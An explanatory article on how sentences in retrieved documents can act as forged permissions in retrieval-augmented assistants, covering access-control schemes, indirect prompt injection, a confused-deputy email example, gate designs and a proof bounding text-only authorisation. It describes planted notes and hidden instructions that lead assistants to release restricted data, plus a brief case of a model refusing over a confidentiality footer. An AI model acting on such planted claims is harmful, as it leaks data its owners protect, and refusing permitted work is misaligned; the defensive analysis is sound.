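# Documents that claim authority over access rules in retrieval-augmented generation

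## Retrieval, permissions and instructions hidden in text

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches stored passages relevant to a question and gives them to a language model, which uses them to answer. Companies, hospitals and public bodies use RAG to build assistants that answer questions from their own files, such as staff handbooks, contracts, support tickets or patient notes. The files the system searches are called its knowledge base, or corpus.

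Most organisations keep a record of who may open which file. The files themselves also contain statements about access. Somebody may have written in a memo that all managers can see the salary bands, or at the top of a policy page that it replaces every earlier version. Such passages are authority claims, meaning statements about who may see or do something, or which document or rule prevails. The software that controls a shared drive checks only the access record, so these claims don't affect it. But a language model processes the text of the files and may act on a claim, whether the writer intended that or was just careless.

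### From a stored file to an answer

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method under this name. A language model stores what it learned in its parameters, the numbers set during training, where single facts are hard to look up or correct. Lewis and colleagues therefore connected a model to a searchable index of Wikipedia and showed that replacing the index updated the system's answers.

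Models are far larger now, but the steps are much the same. Suppose a firm of forty people has connected an assistant to its shared drive, and Ben, who works in sales, asks it how much parental leave he can take.

The system splits each file into chunks before it receives any questions. Lewis and colleagues split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) gives the usual range as 100 to 1,000 tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that chunk size is a compromise, because a long chunk can obscure its main point and a short one can split an idea in two. Splitting can also remove context that a human reader would rely on. For example, if a line granting managers access to a file appeared under the heading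 "Proposals rejected in March", the line and the heading may end up in different chunks.

An embedding model then converts every chunk into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The system stores the vectors in a database of their own. When Ben's question arrives, the system converts it too and compares the result with the stored vectors. A common measure is cosine similarity, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses for this step. Written out in full, it is

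$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\sum_j a_j b_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_j b_j^2}}$$

where *a_j* is the *j*-th number in the question's vector and *b_j* the *j*-th number in the chunk's. The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom line divides out their lengths, so that only direction counts.

Real vectors have hundreds of entries or more, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. In this example, Ben's question is (3, 4), the handbook's chapter on leave is (4, 3), the firm's annual salary review is (5, 0) and a notice about fire drills is (4, −3). The leave chapter scores 24/25, or 0.96, the salary review scores 15/25, or 0.60, and the fire notice scores 0. The system then keeps the *k* chunks with the highest scores, which is called top-k selection. If *k* is 2, Ben's question about leave retrieves both the leave chapter and the salary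 review. The formula doesn't account for who wrote a chunk, whether it is accurate or whether Ben is allowed to read it. There is also no minimum score, so a chunk only has to rank among the top *k* to be retrieved.

Lewis and colleagues trained their system with *k* at 5 or 10, and *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) still uses 5 in its main experiments. Working systems add further steps. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a pipeline that rewrites the question into one or more search queries and looks for exact matches, such as an invoice number, as well as similar meanings. The pipeline uses approximate search because comparing a question with every stored vector takes too long in a large collection. A second model often re-ranks the candidates more carefully, and the system may also discard duplicates and prefer recent sources.

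Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Security and Privacy*, describe retrieval-augmented generation in three expressions. A retriever takes the question *q* and the knowledge base *D* and returns the selected documents, *D_q*. The system joins these to the question to form an augmented query, *q′* = (*q*, *D_q*), which it passes to the language model *G* as a prompt. The model then produces the answer, *y* = *G*(*q′*).

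Systems usually just join the instructions, retrieved passages and user's question into one piece of text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a standard template that starts with an instruction to answer only from the supplied context and to cite sources. The retrieved chunks follow, each with a number, a source and a page, and the question comes last. The model continues this text token by token, drawing on both the passages and its own parameters, so the passages influence its answer without fully determining it. On one set of test questions, Lewis and colleagues found that their system answered correctly in 11.8% of cases where no retrieved passage contained the answer.

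### Who may read what

The salary review belongs to Amira, who runs human resources (HR), and Ben should not be able to read it. Keeping it from him involves two checks. Authentication establishes that the person at the keyboard is Ben, typically through a login. Authorisation then determines whether Ben may access a particular file. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses "access control" as another name for authorisation. In a RAG system, the rights that matter are those of the requester, the person for whom the system retrieves documents.

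Firms write authorisation rules in several styles, and the differences show best when somebody changes jobs.

| Kind of rule | The firm's rule for the salary review | What happens when Ben moves to HR |
|---|---|---|
| Access-control list (ACL) | Amira and Clara may read this file | Amira adds Ben's name, and the owners of sales files must remember to delete it from theirs |
| Role-based | Anyone with the role "HR officer" may read this file | An administrator takes away Ben's sales role and gives him the HR one |
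| Attribute-based | Staff whose department is HR may read files of the type "pay" during office hours | A clerk updates the department field in Ben's staff record |
| Relationship-based | Members of the group that owns a folder may read every file in it | An administrator records Ben as a member of the group |

An ACL is the simplest of these and the most laborious. Every file needs its own list, and Hu and colleagues point out that people accumulate rights over the years when nobody prunes the lists. Roles can be managed centrally, but they multiply when access depends on several things at once, such as a job, a location and a training certificate. Attribute-based control handles such combinations by checking the attributes of the person, the file and the circumstances against a rule at the time of each request. Hu and colleagues regard ACLs and roles as in some ways special cases of attribute-based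 control, with identity or role as the only attribute.

Relationship-based access control started with social networks, where a photograph might be open to its owner's friends (*Greedy and Evolutionary Algorithms for Mining Relationship-Based Access Control Policies*, 2017). Rizvi (2015) gives the clearest case for it in *Relationship-Based Access Control for OpenMRS*, a study of medical records software: a patient's record should be open to that patient's own family doctor, which the role "doctor" cannot express. Administrators enter such rules as triples of subject, relation and object, for example "Ben, member, HR group", and *Identity and Access Management for the Computing Continuum* (2025) shows how a right over a group of resources passes down to each resource in it. Real systems mix relationship rules with roles and attributes. According to *Overlaying Governance* (2026), relationship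 rules can represent roles as groups and express many attribute conditions.

The best-known implementation is Google's Zanzibar, a single service that evaluates permissions for Drive, Calendar, YouTube and hundreds of other clients (Pang, Caceres et al., 2019). It holds trillions of access-control lists and answers millions of requests per second, 95% of them in under 10 milliseconds. Few firms have Google's engineers, but Zanzibar shows that ordinary code can check permissions quickly at very large scale.

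Under all of these schemes, the file's owner or an administrator sets the rule, and a program evaluates it without interpreting the file's prose. Hu and colleagues do allow an organisation to embed a file's attributes in the file itself, provided that the association is assured, for instance by a cryptographic signature. A "confidential" label inside a document can therefore restrict access, unlike the same word in the body text, because a program looks for the label in a designated field and the organisation controls who may fill in that field.

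Deciding on access is also separate from enforcing the decision. In Hu and colleagues' terms, a policy decision point applies the rules and a policy enforcement point carries out the result. When Ben tries to open the salary review, the decision point returns "deny" and the enforcement point withholds the file. Even if that decision is correct, Ben can still see the text if it reaches him by a route with no enforcement.

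A RAG system can easily become such a route. Its database is a second copy of the firm's text, and the permission on the original file limits the search only if the system's builder also applied it to the copy. The builder can do this with a gate, which is ordinary program code that permits or denies each document by rule before the model sees it. A gate would drop the salary review from Ben's results even though it ranked second. Without a gate, the firm could tell the assistant in the prompt not to reveal pay data to sales staff, which would make the language model the enforcement point. If the model also had to work out from the conversation who counts as sales staff, it would be the decision point as well.

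### One sequence of tokens

A language model is an odd component to put in that position because it receives the operator's instructions, the user's question, the earlier conversation and the retrieved passages as a single stream of tokens (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*). Developers insert tags to mark which parts of the stream belong to which role: system, user, assistant or tool. System text should outrank user text, and the model should use the content of tool output, such as a fetched web page, without following any instructions in it.

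These tags are also tokens in the stream. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) notes that model families mark the same role with entirely different special tokens, which each family's developers fix in training. A model therefore learns to treat text according to its tag, and it can learn this imperfectly. Ye and colleagues argue that models often infer who is speaking from the style of a passage instead of its tag. Many RAG applications don't use a separate role for documents and combine documents, safety labels and instructions in one natural-language prompt. *Document-Authored Control-Signal Impersonation* (2026) assumes this arrangement.

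Attackers used to type fragments of the database query language SQL into web forms, and careless sites executed them. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never treats a user's entry as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C (2025) argues that no equivalent exists for language models, because a model only predicts the next token and does not distinguish data from instructions. In his example, a job candidate hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring system to approve it, and the model may comply.

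Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, meaning that the instructions are placed in content the model reads rather than typed by its user. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) first stated the idea in *Not what you've signed up for*. Researchers had previously assumed that the person attacking a model was the person typing to it. Greshake and colleagues observed that anyone who can place text where an application will retrieve it can instruct the model remotely, and they compared processing such text to running a stranger's program. They demonstrated such attacks on Bing's GPT-4-powered chat and on test applications of their own. They listed web pages, emails, and the personal or documentation files that an office assistant searches as possible carriers.

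*Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) distinguishes instructions hidden in text from two related attacks. In direct injection, the user tries to override the system's instructions. Jailbreaking targets the model's safety training to make the model produce material it would normally refuse.

### When a document gains authority

In computer security, privilege escalation means that a person or program obtains rights beyond its allotted ones. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) adapts the idea to text. Suppose that a piece of content *c* enters the system at a certain level of instruction, *P*(*c*), with tool output below the user and the user below the system. The harness, which is the program that assembles the model's input, may then copy, summarise or store the content several times. Escalation occurs if after *k* such operations the harness presents the content at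 a higher level than the one it came from:

$$P_{\text{har}}^{(k)}(c) > P(c)$$

For example, an assistant might summarise a wiki page in its notes, and the next day the harness might insert those notes among the operator's instructions. The definition depends only on where the text is placed, so it applies even if the model doesn't act on the text and no harm follows.

That definition is too narrow for Ben's firm, since a document can gain authority without moving. The harness may correctly label a passage as retrieved text, and the model may still treat a sentence in it as a rule. Defined broadly enough to cover both cases, document-borne privilege escalation occurs when text in a stored document acquires authority over the system's behaviour that neither the access policy nor the operator gave it. As a result, Ben might see the salary review, his text might steer a search that runs with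 Amira's rights, or one page might crowd out others that Amira should have seen.

Ben could also try to persuade the assistant himself by typing that he has just joined HR. That attempt is easier to contain because the system has authenticated him, the log links his message to his account, and he can extract only what the assistant can reach in his own session. If a gate has already removed the salary review, he can't get anything from that file by persuading the model.

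A document can take effect when its writer is absent. *Document-Authored Control-Signal Impersonation* assumes an attacker who cannot change the system's instructions, the model, the safety policy, the search or the user's question, and who can only write something retrievable, such as a wiki entry, a support ticket or a comment. Corpus poisoning, the planting of documents to corrupt a system's answers, relies on the same ability to add retrievable text. The text has no effect unless it ranks among the top *k* chunks, which is a real constraint on the writer. If it does, it takes effect in the session of whoever asked the question, and that person may have far wider rights than the writer and suspect nothing. There may also be no attacker. Greshake and colleagues noted in 2023 that retrieved text had already triggered unwanted behaviour by accident, and an outdated memo about salary bands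 could do the same.

One person can use both routes. If Ben can edit the wiki, he can write a page about who is entitled to see pay data and then ask the assistant an ordinary question. His conversation log would look harmless, so an investigator would have to find the page to see what he had done.

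## How a sentence in a document can act as a permission

Ben's page about who may see pay data would work for him only if the assistant showed him the figures. An authority claim can also do harm without widening the requester's access, and a safeguard against one kind of harm may not prevent another.

### Three effects of an authority claim

In a release against policy, the requester receives data that the access policy denies them. For example, Ben asks about pay, the assistant retrieves a sentence that grants everyone access to the pay files, and it shows him figures that only HR may read. This breaks confidentiality, the property that only entitled people learn the data. It is also privilege escalation by the requester in the ordinary sense, although Ben may not have planned it. If a colleague wrote the sentence, Ben gets the same figures by asking an ordinary question.

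An attacker can obtain restricted information by misusing the rights of a requester who has access to it. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from Microsoft, gives an example with an email assistant. Bob can send Alice emails but can't read her mailbox. He hides an instruction in a message about arranging a meeting. When Alice asks the assistant to draft a reply, it searches her mailbox, finds that a project's revenue is $7 million and suggests meeting on 7 May. Alice sees nothing odd in the date and approves the draft, which sends Bob the figure. Bob used an instruction, but a statement that he was cleared to see project figures might have worked too.

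The assistant in this example opened only files that Alice could read, so a check on her rights alone would have found nothing wrong. Security researchers call such a program a confused deputy, because it uses one person's authority for another person's purposes. Confidentiality fails when the reply reaches Bob. If the assistant can also edit files, Bob might get it to use Alice's rights to change a record. That would break integrity, the property that information stays correct and only authorised people alter it.

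A document displaces other sources when it makes the model ignore documents that the requester was entitled to have considered. False content alone does not necessarily do this. *ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes a test in which a fake sales report was planted among the documents available to Microsoft's Copilot. Copilot presented the fake and genuine figures together, and dropped the genuine ones only once the planted text also claimed to outrank other documents. The answer then loses integrity. If the text makes the assistant decline to answer, the requester loses availability, which is the ability to get information they are entitled to when they need it.

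Of the three effects, only release against policy gives the requester data beyond their rights. In Bhatt and colleagues' example the writer gains, and in displacement nobody gains access to anything. *When Context Gets Root* describes an escalation in the rank of a text, not in anyone's right to data, though a text that has risen in rank could then cause any of the three effects.

### One note in three designs

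Suppose the shared drive at Ben's firm holds 1,000 documents, including 40 that only HR may read. One of the 40 is the table of pay bands. Somebody has written on the wiki, which all staff can read, that all staff may now see the pay bands, but nobody has changed the table's access-control list. Ben asks the assistant for the pay band of his job. The answer depends on how the firm built the assistant. The outcomes for designs A, B and C are inferred from how each design works, not from experiments.

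In design A, the assistant searches through a single service account, which is a login for a program rather than a person. This account can read all 1,000 documents, and the firm has written an access rule in the prompt against showing HR documents to staff outside HR. Because Ben's question is about pay, the pay-band table and the wiki note are both likely to rank among the top *k* chunks. The prompt then contains the firm's rule, the table and a sentence that contradicts the rule. The word "now" makes the note look like an update, and genuine policy changes are worded the same way. If the model follows the note, it shows Ben the table, which violates the firm's policy.

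*Document-Authored Control-Signal Impersonation* provides the closest experimental evidence. The prompt forbade six models to reveal a made-up credential, while text planted in a retrieved document presented the credential as official, verified or open to quotation. Average disclosure ranged from 1.2% of trials with GPT-5.5 to 96.7% with GLM-4.7, though GLM-4.7 often disclosed the credential even without the planted text. In a further test on two other models, replacing the credential with a placeholder before it entered the prompt reduced exact disclosure to zero, even with the planted text still present.

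OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, already advises against design A. *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, an entry in its list of risks, tells developers not to delegate authorisation to the model, through the prompt or otherwise, because these checks need to be deterministic and auditable.

Design B puts a gate before the search. The gate takes Ben's identity from his login, looks up which documents he may read and limits the search to those 960. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) describes several common ways to build this, including access attributes stored with each chunk, separate indexes for different groups, and gateways outside the database. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) specifies a strict version. Its gate doesn't read the documents' content or the request's wording, and it denies anything it can't positively permit.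 The assistant has the requester's permissions and no others.

The wiki note therefore does not affect the decision. It is one of the 960 documents, so the model may well read it, but the model cannot copy the pay-band table because the table is not among them.

It can still misinform Ben. The assistant might tell him he is entitled to see the pay bands but that it can't find them, or it might fill the gap with an old figure from a document he can read. Ben might then forward the answer to Amira, and if she trusts the assistant more than her own memory of the policy, she may send him the table herself. Mu and colleagues note that traditional access control also struggles against indirect prompt injection because the planted text may sit in a document with a low classification.

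The gate's position before the search also matters. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates filtering after the search as insufficient alone, because the store has already returned the forbidden chunk and only the filter keeps it from the model. Filtering late can also make answers worse. If *k* is 5 and four of the best five chunks come from HR files that Ben may not read, he is left with one chunk, whereas a gate before the search would have given him the best five he may read. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends that a document closed to a user have no influence on that user's search results.

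Design B has a drawback when the note is true. Suppose Amira wrote it because the firm had decided to open the pay bands. The gate would still deny Ben the table until an administrator changed the access-control list. If the system stores access attributes with each chunk, the change also has to reach every chunk of the table.

The gate helps less when Amira is the requester. She is allowed to read all 1,000 documents, so the note and the pay-band table can end up in the same prompt. If she is drafting a reply to Ben, the model could treat the note as permission to include figures from the table. Bhatt and colleagues would have the gate check everyone who will receive the output. Ben would fail that check, and the assistant would have to leave the table out or get Amira's explicit consent.

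Design C uses the same gate as design B, but a language model writes the labels that the gate reads. Before anyone asks a question, the model reads each document and assigns it an access label based on its text. This design is attractive because nobody has to label 1,000 documents by hand.

If the labelling model sees one document at a time, the wiki note affects only its own label, and "all staff" is the right label for a wiki page. The claim can still reach the pay-band table if the firm gives the labelling model its written policies as background, including the note, or if someone in HR pastes the announcement at the top of the table. The model might then label the table "all staff". The gate would enforce that label and release the table to Ben and every other employee who asked, until somebody corrected the label.

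In design C, whoever writes a document influences its label. With an ordinary access-control list, the firm can let people edit a file without letting them change who may read it. Suppose Ben fills in the first half of his annual review form and his manager adds comments underneath that only HR may read. Ben's text is half of what the labelling model uses to choose the label. If he has written that the form is open to the employee it concerns, the label may give him access to his manager's comments.

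Thornton and colleagues explain the problem by separating a document's sensitivity from the question of who may read it. Sensitivity is descriptive, and the text is evidence for it, but access is normative, so somebody with authority has to decide it. One firm may publish its pay bands and another may keep them secret, even if the two tables look exactly alike. In their tests, which involved no attacker, models assigned the right sensitivity to 78–86% of documents but the right access list to as few as 23%.

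People also mislabel documents, and design B depends on labels as much as design C does. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting RAG systems, reports that some defences remained vulnerable when 5% to 10% of document labels were wrong. But if Amira sets the label on the pay-band table, a page on the wiki can't change it.

### Repeated tries

Design A carries a risk every time someone asks about pay. Suppose that the model correctly withholds the pay-band table in 98% of the queries where both the table and the note are in the prompt. Suppose also that the queries are independent, which means that the outcome of one does not change the odds for the next. The probability that the model withholds the table *n* times in a row is then 0.98 multiplied by itself *n* times, and the probability of at least one release is

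$$P(\text{at least one release}) = 1 - 0.98^{n}$$

Over 200 queries, or five from each person in a firm of forty, the chance of at least one release is 1 − 0.018, or about 98%. The expected number of releases is four, and the chance of at least one passes 50% at the 35th query.

More reliable models delay the problem:

| Share of queries in which the model withholds the table | At least one release in 10 queries | In 50 queries | In 200 queries | In 1,000 queries |
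|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 18% | 64% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |

Whether these odds are acceptable depends on what the model is protecting. If the model releases the pay-band table even once, Ben can copy it and pass it round the office. An occasional wrong answer about parental leave does much less damage, because someone can correct it.

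The independence assumption is strong. If the outcome depended entirely on how the employee worded the question, and 2% of wordings always produced the table while the rest never did, repeating one randomly chosen wording 200 times would give only a 2% chance of seeing the table. Trying 200 different wordings chosen at random would again give about a 98% chance. An employee who learns from each refusal may do better still.

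In design C, the risk arises when the model labels the documents. If it has a 2% chance of wrongly labeling each of the 40 HR files as open, and the errors are independent, the chance that it mislabels at least one is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. Each question staff ask gives them another chance to come across a mislabeled file, but doesn't create more wrong labels.

The gate in design B always makes the same decision for the same requester and label. If an administrator has set a permission wrongly, the first request will succeed and so will every later one, so repeating the request makes no difference. Such an error is also easier to repair because, as Thornton and colleagues point out, the fault lies in a single rule or label that somebody can find and edit.

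### Claims that nobody meant as an attack

Most people who write about access in a company document are just doing their jobs, but an innocent sentence could have the same effects as a planted one. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* notes that data poisoning can be unintentional and that combined sources can contradict one another, although it gives no figures for how often either happens.

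Outdated policies are the simplest case. Suppose Ben's firm let all managers see the pay bands in 2022 and withdrew the permission in 2024. Both versions are still on the shared drive, and since they use nearly the same words, they get nearly the same similarity score. If only the 2022 version is among the top *k* chunks retrieved, the model's context contains a clear permission and no sign that it was withdrawn.

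Preferring recent documents would help here, but it would make drafts a bigger problem, because a proposal that HR circulated last week is newer than the policy in force. People also tend to write draft policies as if they already applied, and a chunk from page three may not include the word "draft" from the title page.

A policy can also be current and correct but apply to somebody else. The engineering department might have a page stating that everyone on the team may open all project files. Its readers know that "the team" means the engineers. If Ben, who is not an engineer, asks whether he may see the costs of a customer's project, the assistant could retrieve that sentence and apply it to him.

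In design A, any of these passages could cause the system to release a restricted file. A scan for malicious text would probably miss them, because they contain no hidden text and no commands to the model. To detect the fault, the software would need information on which policy is in force and whom it covers.

Notices can also make an assistant too strict. Many firms add a footer to every email stating that the message is confidential and meant only for the addressee. If Ben asks for a summary of an email from a customer, the model might treat the footer as a rule and refuse, even though Ben is the addressee. The gate in design B can't prevent this loss of availability because the model refuses after the gate has let the email through. In design C, the word "confidential" on a standard cover sheet could lead the labelling model to restrict a file that the whole sales team needs.

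It is uncertain how readily current models would refuse on these grounds. In one experiment in *Document-Authored Control-Signal Impersonation*, Qwen3.5-397B disclosed the credential in 67% of trials with a label against quoting and 68% without it. But the task required an exact line of configuration text, and a model might respond differently to a footer when it summarises an ordinary email.

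## Arguments and proofs: why text cannot establish its own authority

Anyone at Ben's firm could have typed the wiki note about pay bands. Design A relied on the model to decide whether to trust the note, while the gate in design B did not use it. Decades before language models existed, computer scientists had reasons to prefer a gate, based on who holds authority and what sort of mechanism should check it. In 2026 researchers added proofs about whether any reader, however capable, could tell a genuine permission from a forged one.

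### The compiler and the billing file

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers ran a compiler from a system directory called SYSX and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The staff gave the compiler a licence to write files in SYSX so that it could record statistics there on how customers used the programming language. SYSX also held the billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and entered it as the destination for debugging output. Because the compiler had a licence to write in SYSX, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

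Every check had worked correctly. According to Hardy, the compiler held authority from two sources, the customer and the licence, and could not indicate which one it was using for a given file. One obvious fix, banning output to SYSX, would block people with a legitimate reason to write there. Another, banning the billing file's name, would leave every other sensitive file exposed. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

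Hardy's solution was the capability. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial paper, define a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may access the object it names. With capabilities, the customer hands the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of the file's name. A customer with no ticket for the billing file can't direct the compiler to write to it.

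The assistant in design A is in the same position as the compiler. When it fetches the pay-band table, it uses the service account's authority for Ben's purpose. The wiki note makes this look approved, but the fault existed before anyone wrote the note, just as the compiler's code became wrong on the day the compiler received the licence. Design B searches with Ben's rights alone, so his session doesn't have the service account's extra authority.

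Amira's sessions are harder, because a check on her rights passes even when Ben's text prompted the search. This case is one answer to Hardy's exercise of showing that access lists do not solve the problem. With capabilities, a request to answer Ben's question about holiday dates might give the assistant tickets for the calendar and Ben's message, but not for the table. But somebody has to choose the tickets for each request, and if a language model does this after reading Ben's message, Ben can influence the choice.

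### What a checking mechanism needs

The US Air Force had a related problem in the early 1970s. It wanted to store material at several levels of secrecy on one computer, although some users were not cleared to see all of it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the advice of a panel of specialists, who assumed that the attacker already had a legitimate account. Their central idea was the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. An authority outside the program sets that list.

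Anderson required the checking mechanism to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely. He showed how demanding these requirements were by applying them to GCOS III, a commercial operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but mostly suspended that check while the operating system worked on the user's behalf. The operating system itself didn't qualify as the checker either, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions and testers had already broken into it.

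Three years later Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles, which Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, still taught from the original page. Two of the eight bear directly on permissions in documents. Complete mediation requires a check of authority on every access to every object and a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. Under fail-safe defaults, the system denies access unless it finds a permission. Saltzer and Schroeder reasoned that a mistake in a system that grants explicit permissions tends to deny someone access, which people notice quickly, while a mistake in a system that lists exclusions tends to allow access, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

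A gate can be small. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) describes a broker that authorises agents' actions in about 160 lines of Python. The paper comes from a vendor of such products.

| Requirement | A gate that checks Ben's login against an access-control list | A model that reads permissions from documents |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can tamper with it | Ben can edit the wiki, but not the list or the gate's code | Anyone who can write a retrievable page can supply the deciding evidence |
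| The system always invokes it | The search returns nothing until the gate has run | The model can answer without applying the rule in its prompt |
| People can test it completely | Short code and a finite set of rules | Billions of parameters and no complete list of possible wordings |
| It checks every access | It must cover every chunk as well as the original file | The text is in the prompt before the model decides anything |
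| It denies by default | No entry on the list means no access | The prompt forbids certain releases, so a lapse lets the table out |

The requirement of complete testing counts most against the model. Anderson observed that the "tiger teams" the military paid to break into its systems could reveal flaws, but if a team found none, the system's security was still unknown. Likewise, a model's security is still unknown after it has rejected 10,000 forged memos in a test.

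A gate doesn't automatically meet the requirements either. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that store the results of earlier checks, because each stored result must be updated when someone's authority changes. An access label stored with a chunk is one such result. Denying access by default also does little if the system accepts permissions from any page, because the wiki note then counts as permission.

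### A bound on judging by text alone

Anderson had no program that could understand a memo anywhere near as well as a person. A good enough reader might recognise genuine permissions and reject the rest, which would weaken his case against letting a program decide. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on how well any reader, however capable, can do this.

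They studied agents, meaning language models that act through tools such as a payment service, and authorisers, the programs that decide what an agent may do. They call a decision process text-only if nothing in its input shows who wrote which part, apart from the text itself. Let *t* be everything the process reads, including one record that matters, such as a notice with an account number. *P_L* is the probability distribution of *t* when a legitimate source wrote the record, and *P_A* is the distribution when an attacker did. The process π then permits the action that the record supports with probability *p_L*(π) in the legitimate case and *p_A*(π) in the attacker's. The theorem is

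$$p_L(\pi) - p_A(\pi) \le \mathrm{TV}(P_L, P_A)$$

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of texts. It is 0 if the attacker's texts follow the same distribution as the legitimate ones and 1 if the two distributions don't overlap. A text-only process can reach the bound exactly, but building it would require knowing both distributions.

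For any given text, the chance that the process outputs yes depends only on that text. So *p_L* and *p_A* are averages of the same function over two distributions. Because the function's values lie between 0 and 1, the averages can't differ by more than the total variation distance between the distributions.

Suppose Amira posts a genuine memo saying "From 1 May, all staff may see the pay bands." Now suppose Ben posts the same sentence in the same format instead, and nothing else in the prompt depends on which of them wrote it. The distance between the two cases is then 0, so a model that accepts Amira's memo 95% of the time also accepts Ben's 95% of the time. A better model or a stricter prompt could lower both rates to 10%, but they would still be equal.

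A model can partly distinguish genuine memos from forged ones when the forgers are careless. Suppose 80% of genuine memos cite a board decision, only 50% of forged ones do, and the two kinds are otherwise alike. A model that accepts only memos with a citation accepts 80% of the genuine ones and 50% of the forgeries. That difference of 30 percentage points is the largest any reader can achieve from the text alone. Once forgers notice the rule and add citations at the genuine rate, the model accepts forged memos as often as genuine ones.

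The theorem doesn't predict that models will accept forgeries, because a reader that rejects every memo also satisfies it, with both probabilities at 0. The gate in design B works this way, so it ignores genuine memos too. The proof doesn't depend on payments, Fei and colleagues' main example, so it applies equally to a memo that grants access.

Role tags separate a user's message from a search result, but they don't remove the bound for documents. Fei and colleagues note that a legitimate document and a forged one arrive through the same tool, so Amira's memo and Ben's forgery would both carry the tag for retrieved text.

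### When a summary takes the user's place

One safe way to choose an agent's permissions is to derive them from the user's request before the agent reads anything else. In a system called Progent, a language model does this and ordinary code enforces the resulting policy. If Amira asks about holiday dates, her request alone determines what the agent may do, whatever Ben has planted.

Long sessions undermine the arrangement. When a conversation nears the model's input limit, the software replaces the earlier turns with a model-written summary, a step known as compaction. Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and in every one the software inserted the summary as a user message. Progent looks for the user's request in user messages, so words from a document could reach it through the summary as if the user had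 typed them.

Fixing the policy at the first request would avoid this, but the agent then completed a second task in only 7 of 60 sessions, compared with 41 of 60 when it had a fresh policy for each request. Fei and colleagues therefore used fresh policies. They ran simulated banking tasks containing text planted to obtain a payment, and had a model summarize each session. The new policy named the attacker's account in 16 of 30 runs when the summary was in the user's position, but in none of 28 when an identical summary was labelled as a tool result.

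If a summary leaves out the attacker's account number, the policy writer has almost no chance of naming it. A policy of ℓ characters contains at most ℓ² different strings, so if the account number has *h* bits of unpredictability, the chance that one of those strings matches it is at most ℓ² × 2⁻ʰ. For a policy of 1,000 characters and 60 bits, that is less than one in a trillion. In the experiments, 918 of 1,472 summaries left out the attacker's identifier, and none of the resulting policies contained it. However, 78 of 410 banking policies from such summaries still allowed the attacker's transfer, because they permitted a payment without specifying the recipient.

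Newer models handled planted commands much better than planted facts. When the attacker wrote an instruction, gpt-5.4-mini and gpt-5.5 flagged it as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the identifier. When the attacker wrote an account number as ordinary business information, the models mostly kept it without a flag. The theorem suggests that this is because a genuine landlord's notice can contain an account number, while a genuine bank record would not contain a command to an AI system. The note about pay bands is closer to the landlord's notice, because genuine notes like it also exist.

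In one experiment, the user first gave the agent the landlord's correct account number and asked what a notice said. The notice came from an attacker and contained a different number. After the conversation was compacted into a summary, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Policies derived from the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases, or 91%. The figure was 59% when gpt-5.5 wrote the policy instead of the older gpt-4o. Policies derived from the user's messages never allowed the payment. Under the summary's policy, an agent running on gpt-5.4-mini paid the attacker in 33 of 80 runs.

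Fei and colleagues' remedy gives the agent and the authoriser different inputs. When a user's message arrives, trusted code attaches a tag computed with a secret key that the agent's tools can't read. At compaction, trusted code copies the tagged messages unchanged and signs the ordered list. Before the next policy is written, a gate verifies the tags, the order and the number of messages, then passes only the user's words to the model that writes the policy, while the agent still reads the summary. If any check fails, the new policy permits nothing.

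The paper proves that, unless someone forges a tag, the policy writer receives either all the user's messages in order or nothing. An attacker can therefore block the agent but can't shape its permissions. The proof assumes that the attacker can't access the keys or message counters and that storage doesn't alter the messages. It also assumes that only the genuine user channel and approved tools can obtain tags, and that these sources carry none of the attacker's text.

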